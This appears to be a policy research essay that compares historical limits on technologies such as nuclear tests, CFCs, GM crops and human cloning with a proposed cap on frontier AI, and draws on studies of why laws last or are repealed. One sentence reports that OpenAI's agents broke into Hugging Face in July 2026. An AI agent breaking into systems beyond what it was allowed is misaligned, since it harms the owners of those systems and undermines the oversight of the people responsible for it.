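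In October 2025 President Trump threatened to resume American nuclear tests, but none had taken place by late September 2026. The UN's disarmament chief warned in August that any new test could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The test ban treaty never took legal effect, but it has outlasted New START, the legally binding cap on American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026 (Stimson Center, *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race*).

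The freeze campaign of the 1980s asked for much more. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes support that no AI campaign has come near:

- In five polls in 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.
- Nearly a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982.
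- In referendums covering about a third of the American electorate, the freeze won in nine of ten states.

A nuclear freeze would have stopped the Reagan administration's arms build-up, and the administration set up a group of officials from several departments to campaign against it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one. Reagan won re-election the next year and never negotiated a freeze, so nobody found out how well inspectors could have verified one.

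Wittner still thinks the campaign largely succeeded. Reagan began saying in 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the superpowers signed major arms treaties in 1987 and 1991. The treaties also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and credited antiwar movements with influencing him. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum post, roughly estimates that protests raised the probability of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points and that of the treaties by 5 to 15. These figures rest on only two to five hours of research per case, but the gap between them is plausible, because it is easier to change a president's rhetoric than to get two rival governments to sign a treaty.

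### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Scientists and environmental groups pressed for limits, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century.

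A few chemical companies, led by DuPont, had the most to lose from limits on CFCs. They fought the early rules, but DuPont came to support an international limit in 1986. CFCs were a small part of its business, and it expected to sell the replacements.

Governments report how much of each chemical they make, import and export, and scientists can check the total by measuring how much is in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

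The Montreal Protocol became much stricter. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. Poorer countries got extra time, as well as money to help them comply. In 2016 members added a group of chemicals that had replaced CFCs but warmed the climate. Once the protocol covers a chemical, a two-thirds majority can tighten its schedule for everyone, so no single country has a veto. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, by contrast, the United States and China could each block a change.

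Protest played a smaller part than science and industry did. *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protests raised the chance of the national bans of the 1970s by 5 to 25 percentage points, and the chance of stricter international rules from 1990 by 1 to 10.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The biologists themselves stood to lose from the pause because it delayed their own research.

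The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended letting most of the work resume under safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out that this let the researchers regulate themselves, much as Aidan Gomez fears AI companies will write their own rules.

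In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. The agency could withdraw grants from scientists who broke the rules, and committees at each institution reviewed proposals. Companies did not have to follow them but generally did.

The NIH started to relax the rules within a few years, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Researchers had found no sign of the feared harm, and the technique was proving useful. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. The limit lapsed, as it should have, because people learned that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

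### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the late 1990s the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops, though no law required it to. Each new crop needed approval, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block any more approvals. Environmental, consumer and religious groups and many farmers wanted the halt, and Green parties in several governments supported it.

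*Go Mobilize* describes how quickly public opinion turned against GM crops. Its author, who also wrote *Efficacy of AI Activism*, has taken part in AI protests. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The rise followed the mad cow disease crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved GM food. Protests against GM crops were mostly small.

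Seed companies such as Monsanto had the most to lose. World sales of GM seed had grown from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998. But shoppers saw little benefit in GM food. Between March 1998 and spring 1999, campaigners got all the major supermarkets to remove it from their products.

Governments could enforce the halt easily, because nobody could legally sell an unapproved seed and laboratories can detect modified DNA in food. Europe later added stricter rules on labelling and tracing ingredients.

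*Go Mobilize* dates the EU's halt on GM crop approvals from 1999 to 2002, though the next approval came in May 2004. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. The ruling changed little, because it could not make farmers plant GM crops or shops stock GM food. In 2018 European farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed, which shoppers rarely noticed.

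### Risky virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals. Such work is called gain-of-function research. Three years earlier, two teams had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Some scientists thought an accident with such a virus could start a pandemic, and in the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu.

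Only about 20 projects were affected. Their researchers objected that the work could help with vaccines and spotting dangerous strains in nature, and officials later let about half of the projects continue. The government checked compliance by reading grant proposals, and it had no such control over research with private or foreign funding.

In December 2017 a system of reviews replaced the pause. Officials sent very few projects through it, and critics thought its definition of risky work was too narrow. The argument that a laboratory leak might have caused the covid pandemic later made the subject far more political. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. A limit that lapses can therefore return, though this one did so only after a pandemic and more than seven years.

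### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

When Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many governments moved quickly to stop anyone from cloning a person. They later banned heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way the future child could pass on. By 2020 more than 70 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it.

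Religious groups, doctors and scientists all supported these bans, partly because the techniques were unsafe. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts. Few people stood to lose much from the bans. Some infertile couples might have wanted a clone, and some families might have used editing to avoid an inherited disease, but donor sperm, donor eggs or embryo screening could help most of them.

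Fertility clinics are numerous and private, so violations of limits on embryo editing are hard to detect before a birth. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime.

The limits on human cloning and embryo editing have largely held. Nobody has shown that a human clone exists, and He Jiankui's experiment is the only confirmed case of gene-edited babies. The limits may face a harder test soon, because American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025.

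### How common restraint is

These six cases are well known, which makes them a poor sample. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists many more technologies that people delayed or dropped, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather control for use in war and a plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Elsewhere Maas mentions about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

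Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the weapons that nobody built. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

But a list of restrained technologies has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the ones that nobody restrained. Nobody has counted how many equally tempting technologies there were in total, so we can't calculate what share societies restrained. Even if all 160 cases are genuine, the share would be 40% if there were 400 such technologies and 2% if there were 8,000.

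Some of the cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas suggests that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. Early batteries also gave electric cars a short range, so buyers may simply have preferred the better product.

AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which requires that somebody expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harm to others. Its researchers have investigated only three of the cases on its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. The list includes CFCs, GM crops and human genetic engineering as plausible but unexamined cases.

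The three investigated cases involved enormous sums, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*.

- **Geoengineering**, which could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power** became about ten times as expensive to build in the United States because of safety oversight, and Italy banned it.
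- **Human challenge trials**, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards rarely allow them.

Social norms were a large part of what limited all three. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its reputation and perhaps its existence, as well as a fine. AI Impacts also found that early opinion among scientists matters a lot. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

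However, AI Impacts gives one main reason to doubt that these cases show people resisting a strong temptation, which is that it isn't clear who would have made money. No company can charge the world for cooling the planet, and Pfizer would not have sold many more vaccines by finishing a month earlier. The people making the decisions may have given up little, even though society gave up a great deal. AI companies, by contrast, can sell what they make.

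### Where AI resembles these cases

The table compares the six cases with frontier AI on five points. Its entries are judgements and leave out a lot of detail.

| Technology | Visible harm | Substitute | Producers | Detecting violations | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Fallout | Underground tests, then stockpile stewardship | A few governments | Easy, except for very small tests | Moderate military value |
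| CFCs | Measured ozone loss | Other chemicals | A few large companies | Possible from air samples | Small |
| Recombinant DNA | None | The same work in safer laboratories | Many laboratories | Hard, but most relied on public grants | A short delay |
| GM crops | None shown | Ordinary crops | A few large companies | Easy | Moderate commercial value |
| Risky virus research | Laboratory accidents | Safer virus research | A few laboratories | Hard without control of funding | Small |
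| Cloning and gene editing | Failures in animals | Embryo screening, donors | Many clinics | Hard before birth | Small |
| Frontier AI | Some incidents, limited damage so far | Existing and narrower models | A few large companies | Easier for large training runs than for research | Very large |

Scientists could measure fallout and ozone loss, which made both hard to dismiss. The GM halt shows that a limit doesn't need proven harm if people are already frightened and distrustful. Limits may later loosen, as those on recombinant DNA did after years without an accident. Loosening them was sensible because small experiments could reveal whether the danger was real, but doing the same with AI could be a mistake. If several years pass without an accident under a cap on AI, voters will not know whether AI was safe all along or the cap kept it safe.

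*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this problem. People learn about a dangerous technology both by using it and by waiting, and holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if what they learn is bad. Yet the paper judges the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a lot from them. That judgement dates from June 2026, and the next month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was small, so the judgement may still be right about 2023, but the break-in shows how quickly the evidence can change.

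**Substitutes.** A company will accept a limit more readily if it can sell something else. DuPont could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and American weapons laboratories got a well-funded programme in place of nuclear tests. The closest equivalent for AI may be what *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls "Tool AI", systems that could be extremely capable but would not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A company might earn a great deal from them, though less than it hopes to earn from systems that can replace whole workforces.

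Alignment research could provide a better substitute. If researchers found a safe way to build very capable systems, companies could switch to it much as DuPont switched from CFCs to other chemicals, and a ban on unsafe methods would meet less opposition. The ozone case also suggests that limits can speed up technical work. Chemical companies had largely stopped looking for CFC replacements in the early 1980s and started again when regulation looked likely.

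The small number of producers is where AI looks most like the successful cases. Only a few companies can train the largest models, and California's SB 27 is aimed at five. But those companies are harder to sway than the universities that planned geoengineering experiments. Harvard put one such experiment on hold about a month after objections from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people. *Efficacy of AI Activism* suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated the research.

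Competition doesn't always reward the least careful country. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West (AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*). This is mildly reassuring for a country that leads in AI and is thinking of slowing down, but less so if its rivals are only a few months behind.

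The 1963 test ban treaty covered only the nuclear tests that negotiators could already detect, so testing moved underground. A cap on large AI training runs could similarly push developers toward smaller runs and better algorithms. Such a cap might still be worth having, because the 1963 treaty reduced fallout, and new monitoring techniques later made a complete ban possible.

A nuclear power plant is easy to recognise long before it operates, but a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one updating a search engine. Barnett describes two ways to monitor chips that run dangerous models, and both are harder than detecting an explosion. One is to look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, and the other is to check that the chips run only approved models.

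A ban on research would be harder still to police. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it. The government had already run most of that research in secret, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for decades.

**Military and economic value.** AI differs from all six cases on this point. A 2023 comparison between the AI and biotechnology lobbies is now out of date. *Go Mobilize* argued that activists had beaten a biotechnology lobby that was probably bigger than the AI lobby at the time. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto was worth over $25 billion in the late 1990s. But Leading the Future alone had commitments of more than $100 million for the 2026 elections, and Anthropic looks ahead in its prospectus to a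 value above $2 trillion.

AI also lacks most of the features that made it easier to abandon other technologies. Maas mentions long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI faces some public aversion but has none of the other features. An atomic aircraft could earn nothing until it flew, whereas each new AI model brings in revenue that helps pay for the next.

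The table leaves out how much cheating each limit could tolerate. The ozone layer could withstand some illegal factories in China, and one scientist's edited babies did not endanger the world. AI Impacts points out that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount people used, so a limit that stopped nearly everyone removed nearly all the danger. A single powerful AI system might threaten everybody, in which case a cap on AI could fail even if people obeyed it as widely as they have obeyed the bans on gene editing.

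### Whether anyone badly wanted what they gave up

People who favour limits take encouragement from this history. Aguirre cites nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction and the bioengineering of humans as proof that humanity can set limits and keep to them. By contrast, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argues in *The Coming Wave* that technologies useful across the whole economy nearly always spread in the end, according to *Efficacy of AI Activism*. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers closed the country for almost 300 years, but neither resisted permanently.

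*Efficacy of AI Activism* replies that these are examples of very long delays. People who want a few extra years for alignment research don't need AI to stay limited forever.

Both readings are partly right, because they address different questions about how often people hold back and what they hold back from. The best test is a technology that governments badly wanted. Sweden pursued nuclear weapons from the 1940s and could have built them by the late 1950s, but it gave up the programme in 1968. Its leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, wanted the money for the welfare state, and faced growing public opposition. Sweden's decision shows that a country can turn down even nuclear weapons, particularly if they might make it less safe.

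The great powers have not done the same. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what researchers have learned from comparing AI with nuclear technology, includes a warning that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The review also notes that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible. On AI, the United States and China are in a position like that of the superpowers, not Sweden. China might see a cap that froze capabilities while American companies were ahead much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

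When the great powers accepted limits, they kept what they valued most. They stopped nuclear tests but kept their warheads. The freeze, which would have ended their build-up, failed despite overwhelming public support. The nearest AI equivalent would let companies keep and sell the models they have while restricting how fast they build stronger ones. AI Impacts likewise argues that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop it from spreading once people know how to make it and can see its benefits.

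How long a limit has to last matters as much as how strong it is. The first halt to nuclear testing and the pause on virus research each lasted about three years, the European halt on GM crops about five, and the biologists' pause seven months. Pacing AI for a year or two would have precedents, though much less money was at stake in those cases. None of these cases is a precedent for a decades-long ban on something that both superpowers expect to make them richer and stronger.

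## Studies of why some laws last and others are repealed

Famous cases are a small and unusual sample, but political scientists have also tracked large numbers of ordinary programmes and agencies to learn which ones end, when and why. Hardly any of this work concerns a rule like a cap on AI, which would impose costs on a few companies now to protect everyone later. The closest match is carbon pricing, which makes polluters pay for their emissions to limit future climate change.

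### How often programmes end

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman published a book on whether government organisations are immortal. As Patashnik and Zelizer recount in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), he found that even when an agency closed, another part of the government took over its work.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell later tested this idea on all 2,059 federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003, and found high rates of cuts, alterations and endings, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Eric Patashnik gave their main figures in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme had about a 1% chance of ending and a 4–5% chance of either ending or changing substantially. About 15% ended within 20 years.

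At those rates, only about 10% of programmes would end within a decade, but 34–40% would end or change. The second figure matters more for a cap. If legislators raised the share of computing power a company may use for research from 20% to 60%, the law would still exist but would restrain the company much less.

A programme was more likely to end when the Congress that inherited it had a different party make-up from the one that created it. Age also mattered, but new laws aren't necessarily the most at risk. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, a study of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, found that the risk of closure did not simply fall as agencies aged. Its proposed explanation is that politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn about it. Patashnik cites a similar finding by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead that a law's chance of repeal rises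 for about ten years after the president signs it.

Laws that voters pass directly also seem to last. *How long do policy changes matter*, a forum post about state referendums, puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years. That is equivalent to a constant risk of 1.4% a year, which is close to the federal result. The writer points out that effective altruists have typically assumed a successful campaign gains about five extra years of a policy.

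The table shows how much the yearly risk matters, assuming that it stays constant.

| Yearly risk of repeal | Still in force after 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |

A cap on AI would probably face more than a 1% risk of repeal. Berry, Burden and Howell studied spending programmes, whose recipients have an obvious reason to defend them. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy, argues that rules with concentrated costs and widely spread benefits are less likely to build such support. Even so, a law meant to slow AI for three years would probably last long enough if it passed at all. Keeping a ban in place for decades could be as hard as passing it.

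### When attention moves on

Public attention usually fades long before a law does. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a cycle that many American domestic problems go through. At first only experts and interest groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Some get discouraged, some avoid the subject and others get bored. A newer issue then draws the public's attention, and the old one returns to the news only occasionally.

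The alarm about AI in September 2026 looked like the second stage of this cycle, and the stalled Senate talks may have been the start of the third, though a few months is too short a time to be sure. Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it was no longer exciting. The first two conditions already apply to AI, and the third would apply after a year or two without a frightening incident.

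Downs expected institutions created during a period of public alarm to outlast it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed when Downs wrote. Congress replaced it in 1975 with a smaller agency, which closed in 1981, but programmes the Office had started, such as Head Start for young children, continued in other departments.

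*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or closed an organisation. In most policy areas, activity peaked in one decade, during or just after the height of public concern. In five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, though housing showed no such rise.

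One of the five was defence, where the Cold War is a better explanation than bureaucratic habits. A new organisation can also be weaker than the one it replaces. Still, the study suggests that supporters of a cap should use a period of alarm to create a body that will keep working after the alarm passes.

### How a law makes friends and enemies

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, says a law can change later politics by giving people resources and a reason to organise, and by changing what they notice and how they understand it. A law may also lead people to make commitments that are hard to reverse. American workers pay for the pensions of people who have already retired, so a switch to private savings would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson thinks this made privatisation unthinkable for Ronald Reagan. Britain's equivalent scheme was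 less developed, and Margaret Thatcher managed a large shift towards private pensions.

Policy feedback can also create opponents. In the early 1970s Congress passed business rules that applied to many industries at once. Executives who had seen little in common began to organise together, and groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce regained strength. A cap that covered five AI companies would give most other businesses less reason to oppose it, although chipmakers and investors would still have reason to do so.

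A law can lose support even among the people it is meant to help. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and charged the richest of them up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that all older Americans would have to pay the full $800. Support collapsed, including among the poorer people who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. Patashnik and Zelizer use the case to show how opponents can use misleading information to turn people against a law after it passes.

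*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) studies reforms meant to benefit the general public, including tax reform, airline deregulation and emissions trading. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) notes that such reforms often pass without the support of powerful interest groups and over the opposition of others. Patashnik found that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement and give people a stake in the new one. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but did not change how Congress writes tax laws, and lobbyists won new loopholes.

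A law's popularity when it passes is a weaker guide to whether it will last. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the public often has no settled view of a complex law until it sees the effects, and that organised groups matter more in the long run. Majorities in AI polls are therefore better evidence that a cap could pass than that it would last.

Much of this research relies on selected examples, as its leading figures admit. Pierson complained that examples of feedback were easy to find but that nobody knew how common it was. Patashnik and Zelizer quote a later criticism that researchers had mostly picked cases where feedback occurred. The statistics on repeal are more representative, but they are less useful for identifying which features of a law keep it in force.

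### Four carbon prices

Carbon pricing allows a rough comparison, since governments tried similar policies with very different results.

| Scheme | What the public could see | Who would lose from repeal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price | A "carbon tax" and higher power bills | Few households | Repealed in 2014, after two years |
| Canada's consumer charge | A fuel charge that rose each April | Most households, through rebates | Ended in 2025, after six years |
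| Washington State's carbon market | Higher fuel prices | Transport, clean energy and other projects | Voters rejected repeal in 2024 |
| The EU's carbon market | Costs mostly hidden in other prices | Governments, and firms that had invested in cutting emissions | In force since 2005, with many reforms |

Before the 2010 election, Australian Prime Minister Julia Gillard promised that a government she led would not introduce a carbon tax. Her minority government then introduced a carbon price, which began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne. Tony Abbott made repeal a main promise of his 2013 campaign, won, and repealed the carbon price in July 2014. He let households keep most of the tax cuts and higher benefits that had come with it, so they lost little. He also tried to abolish a public green bank that had its own A$10 billion to invest, but the Senate stopped him, and the bank outlasted the carbon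 price.

Canada's federal fuel charge began in 2019 at C$20 a tonne and reached C$80 in 2024. The government returned most of the money to households. Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax", and in March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the charge his own party had created. Canada kept a separate carbon price for industry, which drivers did not see when they bought fuel.

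Washington State voters rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. In 2021 the legislature instead passed a scheme in which companies buy permits to pollute and the state spends the proceeds. Opponents put repeal to a vote in 2024, and voters rejected it by 62% to 38%. By then the scheme was paying for buses, ferries and many local projects, so its defenders could list what people would lose. Environmental groups, tribes and companies such as BP and Microsoft all opposed repeal. Washington usually votes for Democrats, but the vote to keep the scheme was larger than the 57% Kamala Harris won in the state's presidential vote on the same day.

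The four places differ in many other ways, including energy prices and party politics, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. But Canada's consumer charge and industrial price were under the same federal government, and only the industrial price, which was less visible, survived.

### Why rebates did so little

Many economists expected rebates to protect carbon prices, because most families would get back more than they paid. Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study of Canada and Switzerland, which both paid rebates. They surveyed the same Canadians five times, before and after the carbon price began, and also surveyed Swiss residents. In both countries, many people did not know about the rebate, and those who did tended to underestimate it.

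The researchers then told some participants how much they really received from the rebate. This raised support slightly in Switzerland but may have lowered it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. People's views of the rebate were more closely related to their party than to their finances.

Paying people a dividend from a cap on AI may not make the cap popular, because a small payment to everyone gives nobody much reason to organise. Washington State spent its money on fewer, more visible things, such as a bus service or a school's new heating system, and each had managers and users who would notice if the money stopped.

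### How Europe's carbon market survived

The EU's carbon market nearly failed for years but survived. Governments issued too many permits, the 2008 financial crisis reduced demand for them, and the price sometimes fell almost to zero. In *Durable by Design*, Jordan and Moore (2020) distinguish a rule's survival from the stability of its aims and from its results. They describe a scheme that had become too big to dismantle but was, for many years, too weak to put Europe on course for its climate goals.

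The EU's emissions trading scheme survived partly because the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, does not have to seek re-election. The Commission accepted large concessions to get the market started and later built on them. The 2003 law required the Commission to review the scheme by June 2006 and suggest changes, so it did not need to wait for governments to ask. Each review brought the subject back to legislators' attention.

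The scheme became stricter over time. The number of new permits fell by 1.74% a year from 2013, by 2.2% from 2021 and by 4.3% from 2024. In 2019 the EU also began withholding permits automatically when too many were unused. The Commission had wanted more automatic rules early on, but national governments nearly always opposed them, and most came only after the market was secure.

Jordan and Moore also studied European rules on car emissions, which began as a voluntary agreement with manufacturers. The agreement failed, partly because people drove more and bought larger cars, and a binding regulation replaced it in 2009. This precedent gives hope that the voluntary White House Accord on AI will lead to a law, but the accord has no equivalent of the review built into the European agreement or of the Commission, which was ready to propose the regulation.

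Jordan and Moore conclude that officials probably did not design these policies to create political support. The officials accepted what they could get and then improved it. All 15 versions of the policies in the study lasted at least five years, which suggests that improvisation can work when an institution stays in place to keep improvising.

### Who would defend a cap on AI

Nobody can feel the main benefit of a cap on AI, which is that a disaster doesn't happen. Lasting support would have to come from people who would lose something more definite if the cap were repealed.

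Auditors and embedded evaluators would most obviously gain from a cap, because it would create jobs for them. Makers of equipment for monitoring chips would also gain. But these groups would benefit from inspection more than from a strict limit, and an auditor earns the same whether companies may spend 20% or 60% of their computing power on research. Smaller developers outside the cap might want the leaders slowed down, at least until they grew large enough for the cap to cover them too.

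Safety researchers would have a more direct interest in keeping the cap. SB 27 would let California's emergency services office reserve a minimum share of each large company's computing power for safety. If the cap were repealed, the researchers could lose that computing power to teams building stronger models. But there are few safety researchers, and most work for the companies the cap would restrain.

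A state could win more supporters by copying Washington. It might charge companies for the computing power they use on frontier research and spend the money on hospitals, colleges or help for people who lose their jobs. The recipients would then lobby to keep the scheme, but they would also want the income to grow, and the easiest way to raise it might be to allow more research.

A company that has already paid for a cleaner factory to comply with a law has a reason to want its competitors to face the same rules. A research cap gives companies less reason to defend it, because a company could obey SB 27 by moving chips from research to customers and move them back the day after repeal. The change would be harder to reverse if the company had promised that capacity to customers in multi-year contracts. Tamper-resistant monitoring would also cost money that a company couldn't recover. Pierson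 adds that commitments are stronger when people benefit from doing the same thing as everyone else. Companies might therefore resist repeal in one state if several others had copied its reporting system.

**An agency with its own staff and funds.** SB 27 would give the job to an office that mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. In a bad fire season, AI could easily become a low priority. A separate unit, funded by a fee on the companies it supervises, would depend less on the annual budget and the public's mood. Patashnik and Zelizer compare two federal bodies that fought racial discrimination. The one responsible for employment succeeded, while the housing department, which had less independence, was more exposed to a backlash. But formal independence isn't enough if the companies have all the information and most of the experts. Pierson notes that when regulators depend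 on an industry in this way, the industry can more easily turn its preferences into policy.

### What voters would and wouldn't see

Of the features that help laws last, low visibility is the one a cap on AI could most easily have. A carbon charge raises the price of something people already buy, while a cap on research would prevent models that don't exist yet. It might also make current models cheaper, since companies would have more chips left for customers. Pierson cites research suggesting that voters resent a tax more when they can see it, almost regardless of its size. In this respect, a research cap looks more like Canada's industrial carbon price than its fuel charge.

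But investors would see the cost immediately and could pay for a campaign like "axe the tax" to make it visible to everyone else. Opponents of the Medicare law frightened people about a charge that most would never have paid in full.

A cap that survives because few people know about it is also open to an objection in principle, since the public hasn't accepted it. Patashnik thinks visible benefits are better at creating support among ordinary people, so a cap might do best if the losses it caused were hidden and its results were well publicised, for example in a report on every dangerous fault inspectors found during a waiting period. That would be honest only if the report also estimated the losses caused by the delay.

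### Surviving an election

Australia repealed its carbon price after the first election following its introduction. Patashnik cites Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that laws passed by one party are more likely to face repeal, however many votes they received. A party that loses a vote and stays angry has the members and money to keep fighting the law. Support from even part of the other party is therefore worth some concessions, as long as they don't remove the limit itself.

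The 2010 Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's health insurance law, shows that a partisan law can survive but lose important parts. Congress later removed the penalty for going without insurance and several measures to control costs, but kept the popular ban on charging sick people more. A law that combined a cap on AI with protections for children might likewise lose the cap but keep the protections.

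California is unusual in that its legislature can't change a law passed by voters without their approval, unless the law allows it. A cap on AI passed this way would be safe from a change of governor or a sudden lobbying campaign in the legislature, though Congress could still override it. It would need a clause letting officials update its technical details, or it would become useless within a few years.

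### If nothing goes wrong

A cap would be most at risk after several quiet years. In 2013 Patashnik and Zelizer asked whether the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, would still seem necessary if the stock market were booming in ten years.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023, though stricter supervision might not have saved it. A law limiting AI could be weakened in the same way. Companies could point to years without a catastrophe, and legislators could then raise a threshold that few voters understood, without repealing the law.

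Supporters of a cap would need evidence of danger that doesn't depend on a disaster. SB 27's monthly reports could supply some if companies used them to describe failures they had caught in time, much as airlines report near misses. Regular tests could show whether new models were becoming easier or harder to control. This evidence might also support relaxing the cap, and officials should be willing to relax it, because a rule that nobody could ever loosen would be hard to defend to the people it burdened.

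### Keeping the rule while changing the number

A cap has to change as algorithms improve, because more capable systems can then be trained below a fixed compute threshold. But every change gives opponents another chance to weaken the cap. GOVTRAN's *Durable climate policies for turbulent times*, a post about Jordan and Moore's book, says that constant changes to European climate rules sometimes reduced investors' confidence. Similarly, an AI company that expected a limit to be loosened soon would have little reason to reorganise its research around the current one.

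One solution is to make a law's purpose and the duty to comply hard to change, and its numbers easier to change. A law could set a schedule that tightens each year and let officials depart from it only after publishing their reasons. It could also tie the threshold to a measurement, as the EU does when it withholds unused permits. If tests showed that developers needed half as much computing power to reach a given capability level, the threshold would fall by half. Companies would argue about the tests, but they would have to do so in technical hearings, without reopening the whole law.

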